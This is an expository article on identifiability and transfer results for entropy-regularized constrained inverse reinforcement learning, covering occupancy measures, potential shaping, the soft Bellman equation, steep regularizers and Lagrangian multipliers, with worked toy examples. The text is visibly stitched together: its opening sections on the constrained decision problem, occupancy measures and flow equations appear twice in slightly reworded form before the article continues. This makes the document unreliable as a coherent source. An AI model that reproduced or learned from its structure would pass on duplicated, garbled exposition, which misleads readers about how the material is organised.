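# Identifiability and transfer theorems for entropy-regularized constrained inverse reinforcement learning

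## Constrained decision problems, entropy and inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain an agent's behaviour, usually recorded from a skilled "expert". A reward attaches a number to each action in each situation, and ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. Ng and Russell gave an early statement of the inverse problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Their first result concerned ambiguity, and characterized all the rewards for which a given behaviour is optimal. Related work goes by the names inverse optimal control and structural estimation.

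The usual reason to infer a reward instead of copying behaviour is that the reward should transfer better to new environments. Ng and Russell, as quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, called it the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". For example, a driver's wish to arrive safely still applies on ice, where habits from dry roads are of limited use. But this only works if the learner has found the right reward, which behaviour alone rarely determines. Identifiability theorems state how much of the reward the behaviour determines, and transfer theorems state how well a recovered reward performs once the environment changes. Constraints complicate both, because an observer who sees an agent avoid something cannot immediately tell whether the agent dislikes it or has to obey a limit.

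### The constrained decision problem

A Markov decision process consists of a finite set of states s, a finite set of actions a, a distribution ν₀ over starting states, a reward r(s,a), and the dynamics P(s′|s,a), which are the probabilities of the next state given the current state and action. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 gives step t the weight γᵗ, so that later steps count for less. A policy π(a|s) is a rule that assigns a probability to each action in each state. A constrained Markov decision process adds one or more costs Ψ(s,a), each with a threshold b. The agent looks for the policy with the highest discounted average reward among those that satisfy

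(1−γ) E[Σₜ γᵗ Ψ(sₜ,aₜ)] ≤ b.

The factor 1−γ makes the weights add up to one, so the result is a weighted average. The limit applies to this average, not to each step, so a policy may enter a costly state if it does not do so too often.

A simple example is a toy machine with two states, A and B, and two actions, "stay" and "move". It starts in A, γ is 0.9, and each step earns a reward of 1 in B and nothing in A. With no constraint, the best plan is to move to B at once and stay there. If each step in B also has a cost of 1 and the threshold is 0.5, the machine may spend at most half of its discounted time in B, and that plan exceeds the limit.

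Policies are awkward variables for this kind of problem, because the return is in general not a concave function of the policy. The standard remedy is to change variables. The occupancy measure of a policy is the normalized discounted share of time that the policy spends on each state-action pair:

μ(s,a) = (1−γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ=s, aₜ=a).

For the plan "move to B and stay", the pair (A, move) occurs only at the first step and has a share of 0.1, and (B, stay) has the remaining 0.9. The average reward is the sum of the rewards weighted by these shares, r·μ, and the average cost is Ψ·μ, so both are linear in μ.

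Not every set of shares is possible. Time spent in a state has to come from somewhere, and the flow equations do the bookkeeping. For every state s,

Σₐ μ(s,a) = (1−γ) ν₀(s) + γ Σ P(s|s′,a′) μ(s′,a′),

where the last sum runs over all pairs (s′,a′). The left side is the total share of time in s, which I will write ν(s) in formulas below; the right side adds up the share that starts in s and the discounted inflow from everywhere else.

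## Constrained decision problems, entropy and inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of finding a reward that would explain an agent's behaviour, usually recorded from a skilled "expert". A reward assigns a number to each action in each situation, and ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. Ng and Russell gave an early statement of the inverse problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Their first result addressed its ambiguity by characterizing all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. Related work is also called inverse optimal control or structural estimation.

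The usual reason for recovering the reward rather than copying the behaviour is that the reward should transfer better to new environments. Ng and Russell, quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, called it the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". For example, a driver's dry-road habits are of limited use on ice, where the goal of arriving safely still applies. This only works if the learner has found the right reward, and behaviour alone rarely determines which one that is. Identifiability theorems state how much of the reward the behaviour determines, and transfer theorems state how well a recovered reward performs once the environment changes. Constraints complicate both, because an observer who sees an agent avoid something cannot immediately tell whether the agent dislikes it or is obeying a limit.

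### The constrained decision problem

A Markov decision process consists of a finite set of states s, a finite set of actions a, a distribution ν₀ over starting states, a reward r(s,a), and the dynamics P(s′|s,a), which are the probabilities of the next state given the current state and action. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 gives step t the weight γᵗ, so that later steps count for less. A policy π(a|s) assigns a probability to each action in each state. A constrained Markov decision process adds one or more costs Ψ(s,a), each with a threshold b. The agent looks for the policy with the highest discounted average reward among those that satisfy

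(1−γ) E[Σₜ γᵗ Ψ(sₜ,aₜ)] ≤ b.

The factor 1−γ makes the weights add up to one, so the result is a weighted average. The limit applies to this average, not to each step, so a policy may enter a costly state as long as it does not do so too often.

A toy example is a machine with two states, A and B, and two deterministic actions, "stay" and "move". It starts in A, γ is 0.9, and each step earns a reward of 1 in B and 0 in A. With no constraint, the best plan is to move to B at once and stay there. If each step in B also carries a cost of 1, with a threshold of 0.5, the machine may spend at most half of its discounted time in B, so this plan violates the constraint.

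Policies are awkward variables for this kind of problem, because the optimization over them is in general not convex. The standard remedy is to change variables. The occupancy measure of a policy is the normalized discounted share of time that the policy spends on each state-action pair:

μ(s,a) = (1−γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ=s, aₜ=a).

For the plan "move to B and stay", the pair (A, move) has a share of 0.1 from the first step, and (B, stay) has the remaining 0.9. The average reward is the sum of the rewards weighted by these shares, r·μ, and the average cost is Ψ·μ. Both are linear in μ.

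Not every set of shares is possible, since time spent in a state has to come from somewhere. Write ν(s) for the total share of time in state s, which is the sum of μ(s,a) over the actions. The flow equations require, for every state,

ν(s) = (1−γ) ν₀(s) + γ Σ P(s|s′,a′) μ(s′,a′),

where the sum runs over all pairs (s′,a′). The first term is the share that starts in s and the second is the discounted inflow. In the example, ν(B) = 0 + 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.9, as it should be.

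These equations are linear. Together with the condition that no share is negative, they define a polytope, a bounded shape with flat sides, usually written M. For the toy machine, M is a triangle whose corners are "stay in A forever", "move to B and stay", and "keep moving back and forth", which puts about 0.47 of the time in B. The cost limit of 0.5 cuts off the "move to B and stay" corner, which is at 0.9, and keeps the other two. Dividing an occupancy measure by the state shares recovers the policy, π(a|s) = μ(s,a)/ν(s). In states the agent never visits, the policy can be anything.

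So the constrained problem is a linear program that maximizes r·μ over the μ in M that satisfy Ψ·μ ≤ b. *Denumerable Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Finite Approximations* shows that the same approach works for countably many states and actions, and that policies that ignore the past are sufficient.

An unconstrained decision problem always has an optimal policy that never randomizes, but a constrained one may not. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with a single state and two actions with rewards 0 and 1, where the agent may take the better action at most three quarters of the time. The only optimal policy takes the better action with probability 3/4 and the other with probability 1/4. The agent randomizes because of the constraint, so an observer cannot infer that it is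 indifferent between the actions.

### What entropy adds

Most of the theorems need one more ingredient, a regularizer. At each step the agent pays a penalty Ω(π(·|s)) that depends on how it randomizes in the current state. The common choice is Ω = −βH, where H = −Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s) is the Shannon entropy and β > 0 sets the strength. Entropy is highest when all actions are equally likely, so the penalty amounts to a bonus for randomness. In terms of occupancy measures the penalty becomes

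f(μ) = Σₛ ν(s) Ω(π(·|s)) = β Σ μ(s,a) log(μ(s,a)/ν(s)),

where the second form is for entropy, and the agent's problem is to

maximize r·μ − f(μ) over μ in M with Ψ·μ ≤ b.

*Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2024) presents the same equivalence for unconstrained problems and describes the regularizer as a conditional entropy.

Proposition 3.1 of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour shows that if Ω is strictly convex in the policy, then f is strictly convex in the occupancy measure, which makes the change of variables useful. To see why, consider a mixture of two occupancy measures. In each state, the mixture's policy is an average of the two original policies, weighted by how much time each one spends there. Since Ω is strictly convex, the penalty at this average is no larger than the average of the penalties, and it is strictly smaller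 wherever the two policies differ. Two different occupancy measures under the same dynamics must have policies that differ in at least one state that both visit. Otherwise, the two agents would start from the same initial distribution and choose actions with the same probabilities in every state they reached, so their occupancy measures would be equal.

The restriction to the same dynamics is needed. The printed proof takes any two different non-negative vectors, but strictness fails in that generality because doubling every entry of μ leaves the policy unchanged and exactly doubles f, so f is linear in that direction. The claim holds on M, and uniqueness of the optimum only requires it there. A later paper, *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024), works on M from the outset and proves a quantitative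 version, assuming that every policy spends at least some minimum share of time in every state.

With entropy and no constraint, the optimal policy has a closed form, the softmax:

π(a|s) = exp(q(s,a)/β) / Σₐ′ exp(q(s,a′)/β).

Here q(s,a) is the regularized return from taking action a in state s and behaving optimally afterwards. In the toy machine, with the limit removed and β = 1, one action always leads to A and the other to B, and being in B at the next step is worth 1 more than being in A. After discounting, the gap in q is 0.9. The agent therefore moves to B with probability e^0.9/(1 + e^0.9), about 0.71, from either state, and spends 0.9 × 0.71 ≈ 0.64 of its time there. At β = 0.1 the probability rises above 0.999. If the limit of 0.5 is restored with β = 1, the optimal agent lowers the probability to about 0.56, just enough to meet the limit. Its policy is still a softmax, but for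 a reward that includes a penalty on the cost.

Entropy regularization makes the optimal policy unique because the regularizer is strictly convex, so a reward predicts a single policy. It also ensures that the optimal policy gives every action positive probability. Moving a small probability δ to an unused action reduces reward in proportion to δ but increases entropy by roughly δ log(1/δ), which is the larger effect when δ is small enough. Every action still has positive probability under constraints if some policy satisfies them strictly and uses every state-action pair.

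Other regularizers can make the optimum unique without letting an observer infer the difference in reward between actions. For a single state with two actions, whose rewards are 0 and 2, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour compare entropy, which gives the action probabilities 0.12 and 0.88, with half the squared length of μ, which gives 0 and 1. Both optima are unique, but an observer of the second agent cannot tell how much worse the unused action was.

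This setup is a modelling assumption about the expert. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) describe entropy as a model of bounded rationality, in which the expert leans towards better actions without always finding the best one. *A Relation Analysis of Markov Decision Process Frameworks* (2020) connects regularized decision problems with problems that contain random noise, which suggests another reading of the same formula. On that reading, an agent can choose perfectly at every step and still look random to an observer who cannot see the noise.

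The model also makes assumptions that real experts may not satisfy. It gives some probability to every action, including ones a careful driver would never take. Doubling both the reward and β leaves the policy unchanged, so the theorems can establish the scale of the reward only if the learner already knows β. The 2024 paper does relax the assumption that the expert is exactly optimal, but this adds an error term to the bounds.

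### The inverse problem

In the constrained inverse problem, the learner knows the dynamics, the costs, the thresholds and everything else about the decision problem except the reward. It is also assumed to know the expert's occupancy measure μᴱ exactly, although in practice it estimates μᴱ from a finite number of recorded trajectories. The task is to find the rewards in an allowed class R for which μᴱ solves the regularized problem.

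Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour write this as a single optimization, extending a formula already familiar from the unconstrained case:

minimize over r in R the maximum over feasible μ of r·(μ − μᴱ) − f(μ).

Adding f(μᴱ), which does not depend on r, turns the inner maximum into the expert's suboptimality under r, which is the best return of any feasible policy minus the expert's return. This gap is never negative because the expert's policy is feasible, and it is zero exactly when the expert is optimal for r. So if the expert is optimal for at least one reward in R, the minimizers are exactly the rewards in R for which the expert is optimal. Otherwise, any minimizer is a reward in R under which the expert is closest to optimal.

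Without regularization, any constant reward, such as zero everywhere, is a useless solution to the formula. Every policy then has the same value, so the gap is zero whoever the expert is, and the learner learns nothing from the expert's behaviour. Entropy removes this solution because policies with the same reward can still differ in entropy. Under a constant reward, the unique optimum in an unconstrained problem is to choose uniformly at random in every state. For the toy machine with β = 1 and no limit, that policy has value log 2 ≈ 0.69 under the zero reward, while the expert, who heads for B with probability 0.71, has value about 0.60. The gap is about 0.09, so the zero reward is not a solution.

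No regularizer can reveal a constant added to the true reward, because the constant shifts the return of every policy by the same amount and does not change which policy is optimal. The reward is therefore never fully determined, and how much that matters depends on what the learner will use it for.

### Imitating, identifying, transferring

The least demanding use is imitation, which means behaving as the expert does in the environment where the learner watched it. Behavioural cloning does this without a reward, by fitting a policy directly to the recordings. Inverse reinforcement learning can also achieve imitation. When f is strictly convex, any reward that solves the inverse problem has the expert's policy as its unique optimum in the original environment, so any such reward will do. Swapping the order of the minimum and the maximum shows the connection to imitation, because the problem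 becomes finding a feasible occupancy measure close to the expert's, with f added as a penalty. The allowed class of rewards determines how the learner measures closeness.

The goal of identification is to recover the reward itself, or as much of it as can be inferred from the expert's behaviour. A reward is identifiable up to a class if every reward consistent with the expert differs from the true one only by a member of that class. At best, the class contains only the constants. With one expert and fixed dynamics, the class is larger. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a recent version of this result, in which the class consists of potential shaping (reward changes that cancel out along any path) together with arbitrary changes on state-action pairs that the expert never visits.

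A learned reward can reproduce the expert's policy perfectly and still transfer poorly to another environment, as the toy machine shows. A learner that sees the unconstrained expert might settle on a reward of 0.9 for pressing "move" in A or "stay" in B, and nothing for the other two pairs. This rewards pressing the button rather than being in B. In the original machine, it produces exactly the same policy as the true reward, choosing the rewarded actions with probability 0.71. If the two buttons then swap effects, an agent with the learned reward keeps pressing the same buttons, which now lead to A, and spends about 0.26 of its time in B. An agent with the true reward would adapt and spend 0.64 of its time there. Measured by the true reward with the entropy bonus included, the first agent scores about 0.86 and the second about 1.24.

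The difference, 0.38, is the suboptimality of the learned reward's policy in the new environment. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) use this quantity to define transferability. A recovered reward is ε-transferable to a set of dynamics if, under each of them, the policy that is optimal for the recovered reward has suboptimality at most ε under the true reward. The learned reward above is therefore ε-transferable to the rewired machine only if ε is at least 0.38. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same measure for problems with a fixed number of steps, and scores a reward by its worst suboptimality over a set of environments.

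## One expert with no binding constraint

The simplest case has one expert, one set of dynamics, and no constraint that affects the expert's choices. The learner knows the expert's policy exactly. The problem may still contain constraints, as long as the expert stays strictly below every threshold, which the learner can check because it knows the costs and the expert's occupancy measure. An expert whose constraints are all slack also solves the unconstrained problem, because the regularized objective is concave in the occupancy measure. If an occupancy measure that violates a constraint were better than the expert's, a small enough step towards it would improve the objective and still satisfy every constraint, so the expert would not be optimal.

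Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) that the policy of a single expert with no binding constraint determines the reward only up to potential shaping, which leaves one number per state free.

### From the policy to the reward

Let V(s) be the best regularized return from state s, added up without the factor 1−γ. In state s the agent chooses a distribution m over actions, collects the reward and the entropy bonus, and continues from the next state. Therefore

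V(s) = maxₘ Σₐ m(a) [q(s,a) − β log m(a)], where q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)],

and the expectation is over the next state s′ given s and a. The maximizer is the softmax from the previous section, and putting it back into the sum gives

V(s) = β log Σₐ exp(q(s,a)/β).

This is the soft Bellman equation. It is "soft" because the right side is a smooth version of a maximum, and approaches the largest q(s,a) as β shrinks. The sum inside the logarithm is also the denominator of the softmax, so the policy is π(a|s) = exp((q(s,a) − V(s))/β). Taking logarithms and writing out q gives a formula for the reward:

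r(s,a) = β log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)].

The learner knows everything on the right side except V, so it could compute the reward if it knew V. But the policy depends only on the sum of the immediate reward and the value of what comes next, and the learner cannot determine how much of that sum is immediate reward.

Cao and colleagues prove that V can be any function of the state, so the reward cannot be narrowed down further. For any function v that assigns one number to each state, we can define a reward by the formula with v in place of V. Inserting v into the soft Bellman equation for this reward gives q(s,a) = β log π(a|s) + v(s). Because the action probabilities add up to one, the right side of the soft Bellman equation reduces to v(s), so v solves it.

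It remains to show that no other function solves it. Let V* be a solution, and let g = (V* − v)/β be its scaled distance from v. The soft Bellman equation then becomes

exp(g(s)) = Σₐ π(a|s) exp(γE[g(s′)]).

In the state where g is smallest, the right side is at least exp(γ min g), so min g ≥ γ min g. Since γ < 1, min g ≥ 0. The same argument in the state where g is largest shows that max g ≤ 0. So g is zero everywhere, V* equals v, and the optimal policy for the constructed reward is the expert's policy.

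Counting parameters gives the same number of free directions. With n states and k actions, the reward has nk numbers. The policy determines k−1 independent numbers per state, because its probabilities there sum to one. This leaves nk − n(k−1) = n numbers undetermined.

The proof works for every policy that gives all actions positive probability, so some reward makes any such policy optimal. A single expert's behaviour therefore cannot contradict the model unless the learner restricts the rewards it considers.

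### Potential shaping

Suppose two rewards r and r̃ both explain the expert, with values V and Ṽ. Subtracting one formula from the other removes the policy term and leaves

r̃(s,a) − r(s,a) = η(s) − γE[η(s′)], where η = Ṽ − V.

A reward change of this form is called potential shaping, with potential η. These changes form a linear subspace U. Conversely, adding a member of U to the reward adds its potential η to V and leaves the policy unchanged. So the rewards that explain the expert are exactly r + U.

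Shaping cannot be detected from the expert's behaviour because its terms cancel along any path. At step t the agent receives an extra γᵗη(sₜ) and loses γᵗ⁺¹η(sₜ₊₁), which it gets back at the next step. Only η(s₀) remains, and the agent cannot change where it starts. Choosing the same η in every state changes the reward by a constant, so constant shifts account for one of the n free directions. The other n−1 can change which states and actions appear more rewarding.

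Ng, Harada and Russell introduced potential shaping in 1999 and showed that it preserves optimal policies in every decision problem. Their result does not exclude other reward changes that preserve the policy in a particular problem, and without entropy regularization there are many. For example, Cao and colleagues point out that if an expert always takes the same action in each state, a learner can give that action any positive reward and every other action zero. With entropy regularization and fixed dynamics, only reward changes in U leave the policy unchanged.

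Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also credit this result to *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022), which covers rewards R(s,a,s′) that may also depend on the next state. This adds another kind of freedom. Skalse and colleagues use the term S′-redistribution for any change to R that preserves its average over next states for each state and action. For example, if an action leads to two states with equal probability, the learner can add 5 to the reward for one outcome and subtract 5 from the other. It can also assign any reward to transitions that never happen. Cao and colleagues avoid this by working with the average r(s,a), which is enough as long as the dynamics stay fixed. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the simpler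 form hides important structure.

A shaping term that depends on the actual next state cancels under any dynamics. Once a learner has averaged that term into r(s,a), it generally stops cancelling when the dynamics change, because the average depends on the dynamics under which it was taken.

### The stay/switch example

Consider two states, 1 and 2, and two deterministic actions, "stay" and "switch". Each step earns a reward of 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 2. Let γ = 0.5 and β = 1. The agent can reach either state from either state in one step, so the continuation value is the same from both, and V(1) exceeds V(2) by the reward difference of 1. After discounting, the values of the two actions differ by 0.5, so in either state the expert chooses the action that leads to state 1 with probability e^0.5/(1 + e^0.5) ≈ 0.622.

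If the agent is equally likely to start in each state, it spends about 56% of its discounted time in state 1. A 70% limit on that share would be slack and wouldn't affect anything below.

The learner knows the probabilities 0.622 and 0.378, whose logarithms are −0.474 and −0.974. It can choose V(1) and V(2) freely. Setting both to zero gives log π as the reward. Setting them to their true values, about 2.948 and 1.948, gives the true reward. For "stay" in state 1, the formula then gives −0.474 + 2.948 − 0.5 × 2.948 = 1. The last column below uses V(1) = 0 and V(2) = 2.

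| State and action | True reward | log π | Another solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, stay | 1 | −0.474 | −0.474 |
| 1, switch | 1 | −0.974 | −1.974 |
| 2, stay | 0 | −0.974 | 0.026 |
| 2, switch | 0 | −0.474 | 1.526 |

All three rewards give the same policy. In the last column, both actions in state 2 earn more than either action in state 1, so someone taking this reward at face value would conclude that the expert prefers state 2. The agent still heads for state 1, because leaving state 2 earns 1.5 more than staying there, while leaving state 1 earns 1.5 less than staying.

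Under the reward log π, V is zero everywhere, so the agent ignores the future and picks actions in proportion to the exponential of their immediate reward. Cao and colleagues observe that many inverse reinforcement learning methods implicitly treat the expert as myopic in this way. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that if the learner searches over rewards of the form β log p, where p ranges over a class of policies, the problem is equivalent to fitting a policy in that class by maximum likelihood, which is behavioural cloning. Within a single environment, a learner with no prior restrictions on the reward therefore gains nothing over copying the expert.

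Knowing that the reward depends only on the state, and not on the action, can help the learner a great deal. In the example, a shaping change must then be the same for "stay" and "switch" in state 1, so 0.5η(1) = η(1) − 0.5η(2), which forces η(1) = η(2). This determines the reward up to an additive constant, so the learner can conclude that the reward for a step in state 1 is exactly 1 higher than in state 2.

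The same argument works whenever the actions have sufficiently different effects. Building on Cao and colleagues, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) give this condition as a rank test in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The test subtracts each other action's transition matrix from that of the first action and stacks the differences. If the resulting matrix has rank n−1, one expert identifies a state-only reward up to a constant. In the example, the difference between "stay" and "switch" has rank 1, as required. The test assumes that the true reward is state-only. If "switch" also carries a penalty for effort, a state-only reward may not explain the expert at all. Without the state-only restriction, the learner needs other evidence, such as a second expert in a different environment.

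### Why the regularizer has to be steep

The derivation above relied on the softmax, which is specific to entropy. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour derive the same result with a more general argument that shows which property of entropy is needed.

The agent maximizes r·μ − f(μ) over the polytope M. If the optimum uses every state-action pair, the agent can slightly increase or decrease each pair's share, as long as the flow equations still hold. None of these small changes improves the objective at the optimum, so r − ∇f(μ) is perpendicular to all of them, which makes it a linear combination of the flow equations' coefficient vectors. In the equation for state s, the coefficient on each pair is 1 if the pair is in s and 0 otherwise, minus γ times the probability of reaching s from that pair. Weighting the equations by η(s) and adding them gives η(s) − γE[η(s′)], which is again potential shaping.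 The rewards that explain the expert are therefore ∇f(μ) + U. For entropy, the gradient of f at (s,a) is β log π(a|s), which gives the earlier formula.

If the expert never uses some state-action pair, that pair's occupancy is zero and can only increase. Optimality then requires only that using the pair would not help, so a learner can lower the pair's reward by any amount without changing the expert's behaviour. The class of rewards consistent with that behaviour grows from U to U plus arbitrary reductions on unused pairs.

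To rule this out, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour assume that f is differentiable in the interior of its domain and that its gradient grows without bound as μ approaches the boundary of M. A regularizer with this property is often called steep. No finite reward difference can then push the optimum onto the boundary. Entropy is steep because log π(a|s) goes to minus infinity as π(a|s) goes to zero, and relative entropy is steep too. The squared 2-norm and sparse Tsallis entropy are not. Some researchers use sparse Tsallis entropy because it lets the agent give bad actions zero probability.

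The single-state example from the previous section, with rewards 0 and 2, shows how the class grows. With one state, U contains only the constants, so the learner needs to recover only the difference between the rewards. Under entropy, the logarithms of the two action probabilities differ by 2, which is the true difference. Under half the squared 2-norm, the gradient is μ itself, here (0, 1), whose entries differ by 1. Lowering the unused action's reward further would not change the behaviour, so the learner can conclude only that the difference is at least 1.

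The 2-norm does identify weaker preferences. For reward differences d between 0 and 1, the better action has probability (1 + d)/2, so the learner can solve for d. The same thing happens in the stay/switch example if a penalty of half the sum of the agent's squared action probabilities replaces the entropy bonus at each step. The agent heads for state 1 with probability 0.75 when the reward there is 1, and this probability determines the reward up to shaping. Once the reward reaches 2, the probability is 1, and further increases do not change the behaviour. Steepness prevents this by keeping the probability below 1 for every reward.

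The guarantee is weaker in practice because it assumes exact knowledge of very small probabilities. With a reward difference of 2 and β = 0.1, an entropy-regularized expert takes the worse action about once in 485 million choices. The theorem still holds, but no realistic set of recordings would distinguish this expert from one that never takes that action.

### A wrong temperature

The strength β is also called the temperature (Skalse and colleagues use the letter β for its inverse). Cao and colleagues assume that the learner knows β, which is optimistic when the expert is human. Their formula also shows the effect of using a wrong value.

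Suppose the true regularization strength is β and the learner assumes cβ for some c > 0. The learner then recovers cβ log π plus shaping. Since β log π is the true reward r plus shaping, and a multiple of a shaping term is still a shaping term, the recovered reward is c·r plus shaping, so the error only rescales the reward.

Assuming the wrong β is harmless if the learner uses the same β on deployment, because scaling the reward and β together leaves the policy unchanged under any dynamics. In the stay/switch example, a learner that assumes β = 2 instead of 1 can recover a reward of 2 in state 1. An agent trained on this reward with β = 2 heads for state 1 with probability 0.622, as the expert does. Training with β = 1 instead raises the probability to 0.731. Losses measured with the learned reward are also off by a factor of c.

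Mistakes about how the expert plans can do more damage. Skalse and colleagues also consider a "Boltzmann-rational" expert, which randomizes at each step but evaluates actions as if it would act optimally afterwards. The entropy-regularized expert accounts for its later randomness and values the entropy bonus it will receive. If the expert is Boltzmann-rational and the learner applies the formula above, the recovered reward is too low in states with many good actions, by up to β log k compared with states with a single good one. This follows from substituting the Boltzmann policy into the formula. The entropy bonus would attract an entropy-regularized expert to states with many good actions, but it does not attract a Boltzmann-rational one, so the formula accounts for the difference by assigning those states a lower reward. This error is generally not potential shaping, and rescaling cannot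 remove it. The stay/switch example does not reveal the problem, because both kinds of expert choose state 1 with probability 0.622 and the error is the same in both states.

Skalse and Abate warn that every simple model of human choice will be wrong to some degree. Judging by the formula, the consequences depend heavily on which part of the model is wrong.

### General state and action spaces

So far, the states and actions have come from finite sets, which excludes most problems in robotics and driving. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* extends the theorem to Borel spaces, which can include positions, speeds and steering angles. Its setting also has a fixed number of steps T, no discounting, and a reward that may change from step to step. The policy has a probability density over actions, and entropy is relative to a reference measure, such as length for actions in a bounded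 interval.

A shaping change at step t now has the form ηₜ(s) − E[ηₜ₊₁(s′)], with the potential η set to zero after the last step. The reward changes that cannot be detected from the expert's behaviour are the sums of a shaping change and any change on events that the expert reaches with probability zero. Equivalently, almost surely along the expert's trajectories, the choice of action does not affect the expected future total of the change.

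For example, suppose the stay/switch problem had a third state that the expert could never reach. The learner could assign any reward to that state, because it would never observe the expert acting there. A less consequential case occurs in continuous spaces. The probability of choosing a steering angle of exactly 10 degrees is zero, so the reward at that angle is undetermined, although the reward over any interval around it still matters.

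Under entropy regularization, the starting distribution and the dynamics determine which events an expert never reaches, and its preferences have no effect. The optimal policy for any bounded reward has a density that is positive and finite everywhere, so the optimal policies for all such rewards assign probability zero to the same events. Even an expert that strongly dislikes a state still visits it occasionally if it can. The learner can therefore work out where the gaps in its knowledge will be before it observes any expert.

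This is consistent with the finite theorem, which assumes the policy is known in every state, including states the expert never visits. If the learner knows this here too, potential shaping is the only remaining ambiguity in the reward.

A finite horizon can make the reward easier to identify if the reward does not change over time. The expert's policy changes as the end approaches because fewer steps remain, which helps the learner separate immediate rewards from future ones. Cao and colleagues show that one expert can be enough to identify the reward up to a constant, provided that the learner knows the reward paid at the end and the actions lead to sufficiently varied ways of spending time. For deterministic problems in which the agent can remain in its starting state, a horizon longer than the number of moves needed to reach the farthest state is enough.

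In the stay/switch problem, two steps are enough to recover the difference in reward between the states. Suppose the agent starts in state 1 and receives no terminal reward. At the last step, only the immediate reward matters, and the agent chooses each action with probability 0.5, so the learner can infer that the reward does not depend on the action. At the first step, the agent stays with probability 0.622, which corresponds to a gap of 0.5 between the values of staying and switching. Since the immediate rewards are equal, this gap must come from the next step, and dividing it by the discount factor gives a reward difference of 1 between the two states. If the reward could change between steps, a first-step bonus for staying could explain the same gap, and the learner could no longer determine the difference between the states.

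## One expert with a known constraint that binds

Now suppose that the expert meets one of its constraints with equality. As before, the learner knows everything except the reward. (*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses "inverse constrained reinforcement learning" for a different task, inferring the constraints from demonstrations.) An expert held back by a limit would have exceeded it if allowed, and its behaviour doesn't show by how much.

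### The price of a constraint

In the toy machine from the first section, with β = 1, the limit on time in state B lowers the probability of heading there from 0.71 to 0.556. An unconstrained agent would behave the same way if the reward in B were about 0.25 per step instead of 1. The discounted advantage of being in B has to equal the log ratio of 0.556 to 0.444, which is 0.223, and 0.223/0.9 ≈ 0.25. The limit therefore has the same effect as a penalty of 0.75 per step in B, and this penalty is the multiplier, ξ.

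To find the multiplier in general, we replace the limit with a price. Define the Lagrangian

L(μ, ξ) = r·μ − f(μ) + ξ(b − Ψ·μ), with ξ ≥ 0.

If there are several constraints, each has its own multiplier and the last term is a sum. For a fixed ξ ≥ 0, the agent can choose any occupancy measure in M, including ones that violate the limit, but L subtracts ξ per unit of cost and adds the constant ξb. These two terms add up to at least zero for any policy that satisfies the limit, so the maximum of L over M is at least the best value the constrained agent can achieve. The dual problem minimizes this upper bound over ξ ≥ 0, and strong duality means that the smallest bound equals the constrained optimum.

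Proposition 3.4 of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour states that if strong duality holds and f is strictly convex, the constrained problem with reward r has the same solution as the unconstrained problem with reward r − Ψξ, where ξ solves the dual problem. The problem is concave in the occupancy measure and its constraints are linear, so standard duality theory provides a ξ for which the maximum of L over M equals the ordinary value of the constrained optimum μ*. Because μ* satisfies the limit, its value under L is at least its ordinary value. So μ* maximizes L over M, and the term ξ(b − Ψ·μ*) is zero. A slack constraint therefore has a multiplier of zero. Since f is strictly convex, L has only one maximizer, and the unconstrained agent with reward r − Ψξ must choose μ*.

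Duality also requires Slater's condition, which holds when some policy satisfies the constraints strictly. The paper states this as the feasible set having a non-empty relative interior, which is true of every non-empty convex set, but its proofs use a strictly feasible point. Without such a point, there may be no finite multiplier that enforces the constraint. For example, if a constraint forbids an action entirely, an entropy-regularized agent still gives that action positive probability at any finite multiplier.

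A strictly feasible policy also gives an upper bound on the optimal multiplier. Ying, Ding and Lavaei (2021), in *A Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Entropy Regularization*, show that this bound is the value lost by switching from the constrained optimum to that policy, divided by the policy's slack. With entropy regularization, the slope of the dual function at a multiplier ξ is the slack left by the agent's best response to ξ. If the response exceeds the limit, ξ is too low, and if it leaves slack, ξ is too high. For a single constraint, Ying and colleagues use this to find the optimal multiplier quickly by bisection.

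### Why strict convexity is needed

Without strict convexity, the constrained optimum is still optimal for the penalized reward, but other policies may be optimal too. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show this with the unregularized single-state example from the first section, where the actions have rewards 0 and 1 and the limit on the better action is 3/4. If the penalty on the better action is below 1, an unconstrained agent always takes it, and if the penalty is above 1, the agent never does. The multiplier sets this penalty at exactly 1, so both actions have a net reward of zero and every policy is optimal, including those that break the limit.

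*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a larger example. An agent moves between a base and two regions, and must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at the base. Choosing between the two available moves with equal probability solves the problem. This policy maximizes the weighted reward only when the Lagrange multiplier for each region is 1, but then every location gives the same reward and the agent has no reason to prefer any policy. With other multipliers, the reward-maximizing policies all violate a requirement. An algorithm that keeps adjusting the multipliers can meet the requirements on average over time, but it does so by switching back and forth between policies that violate them.

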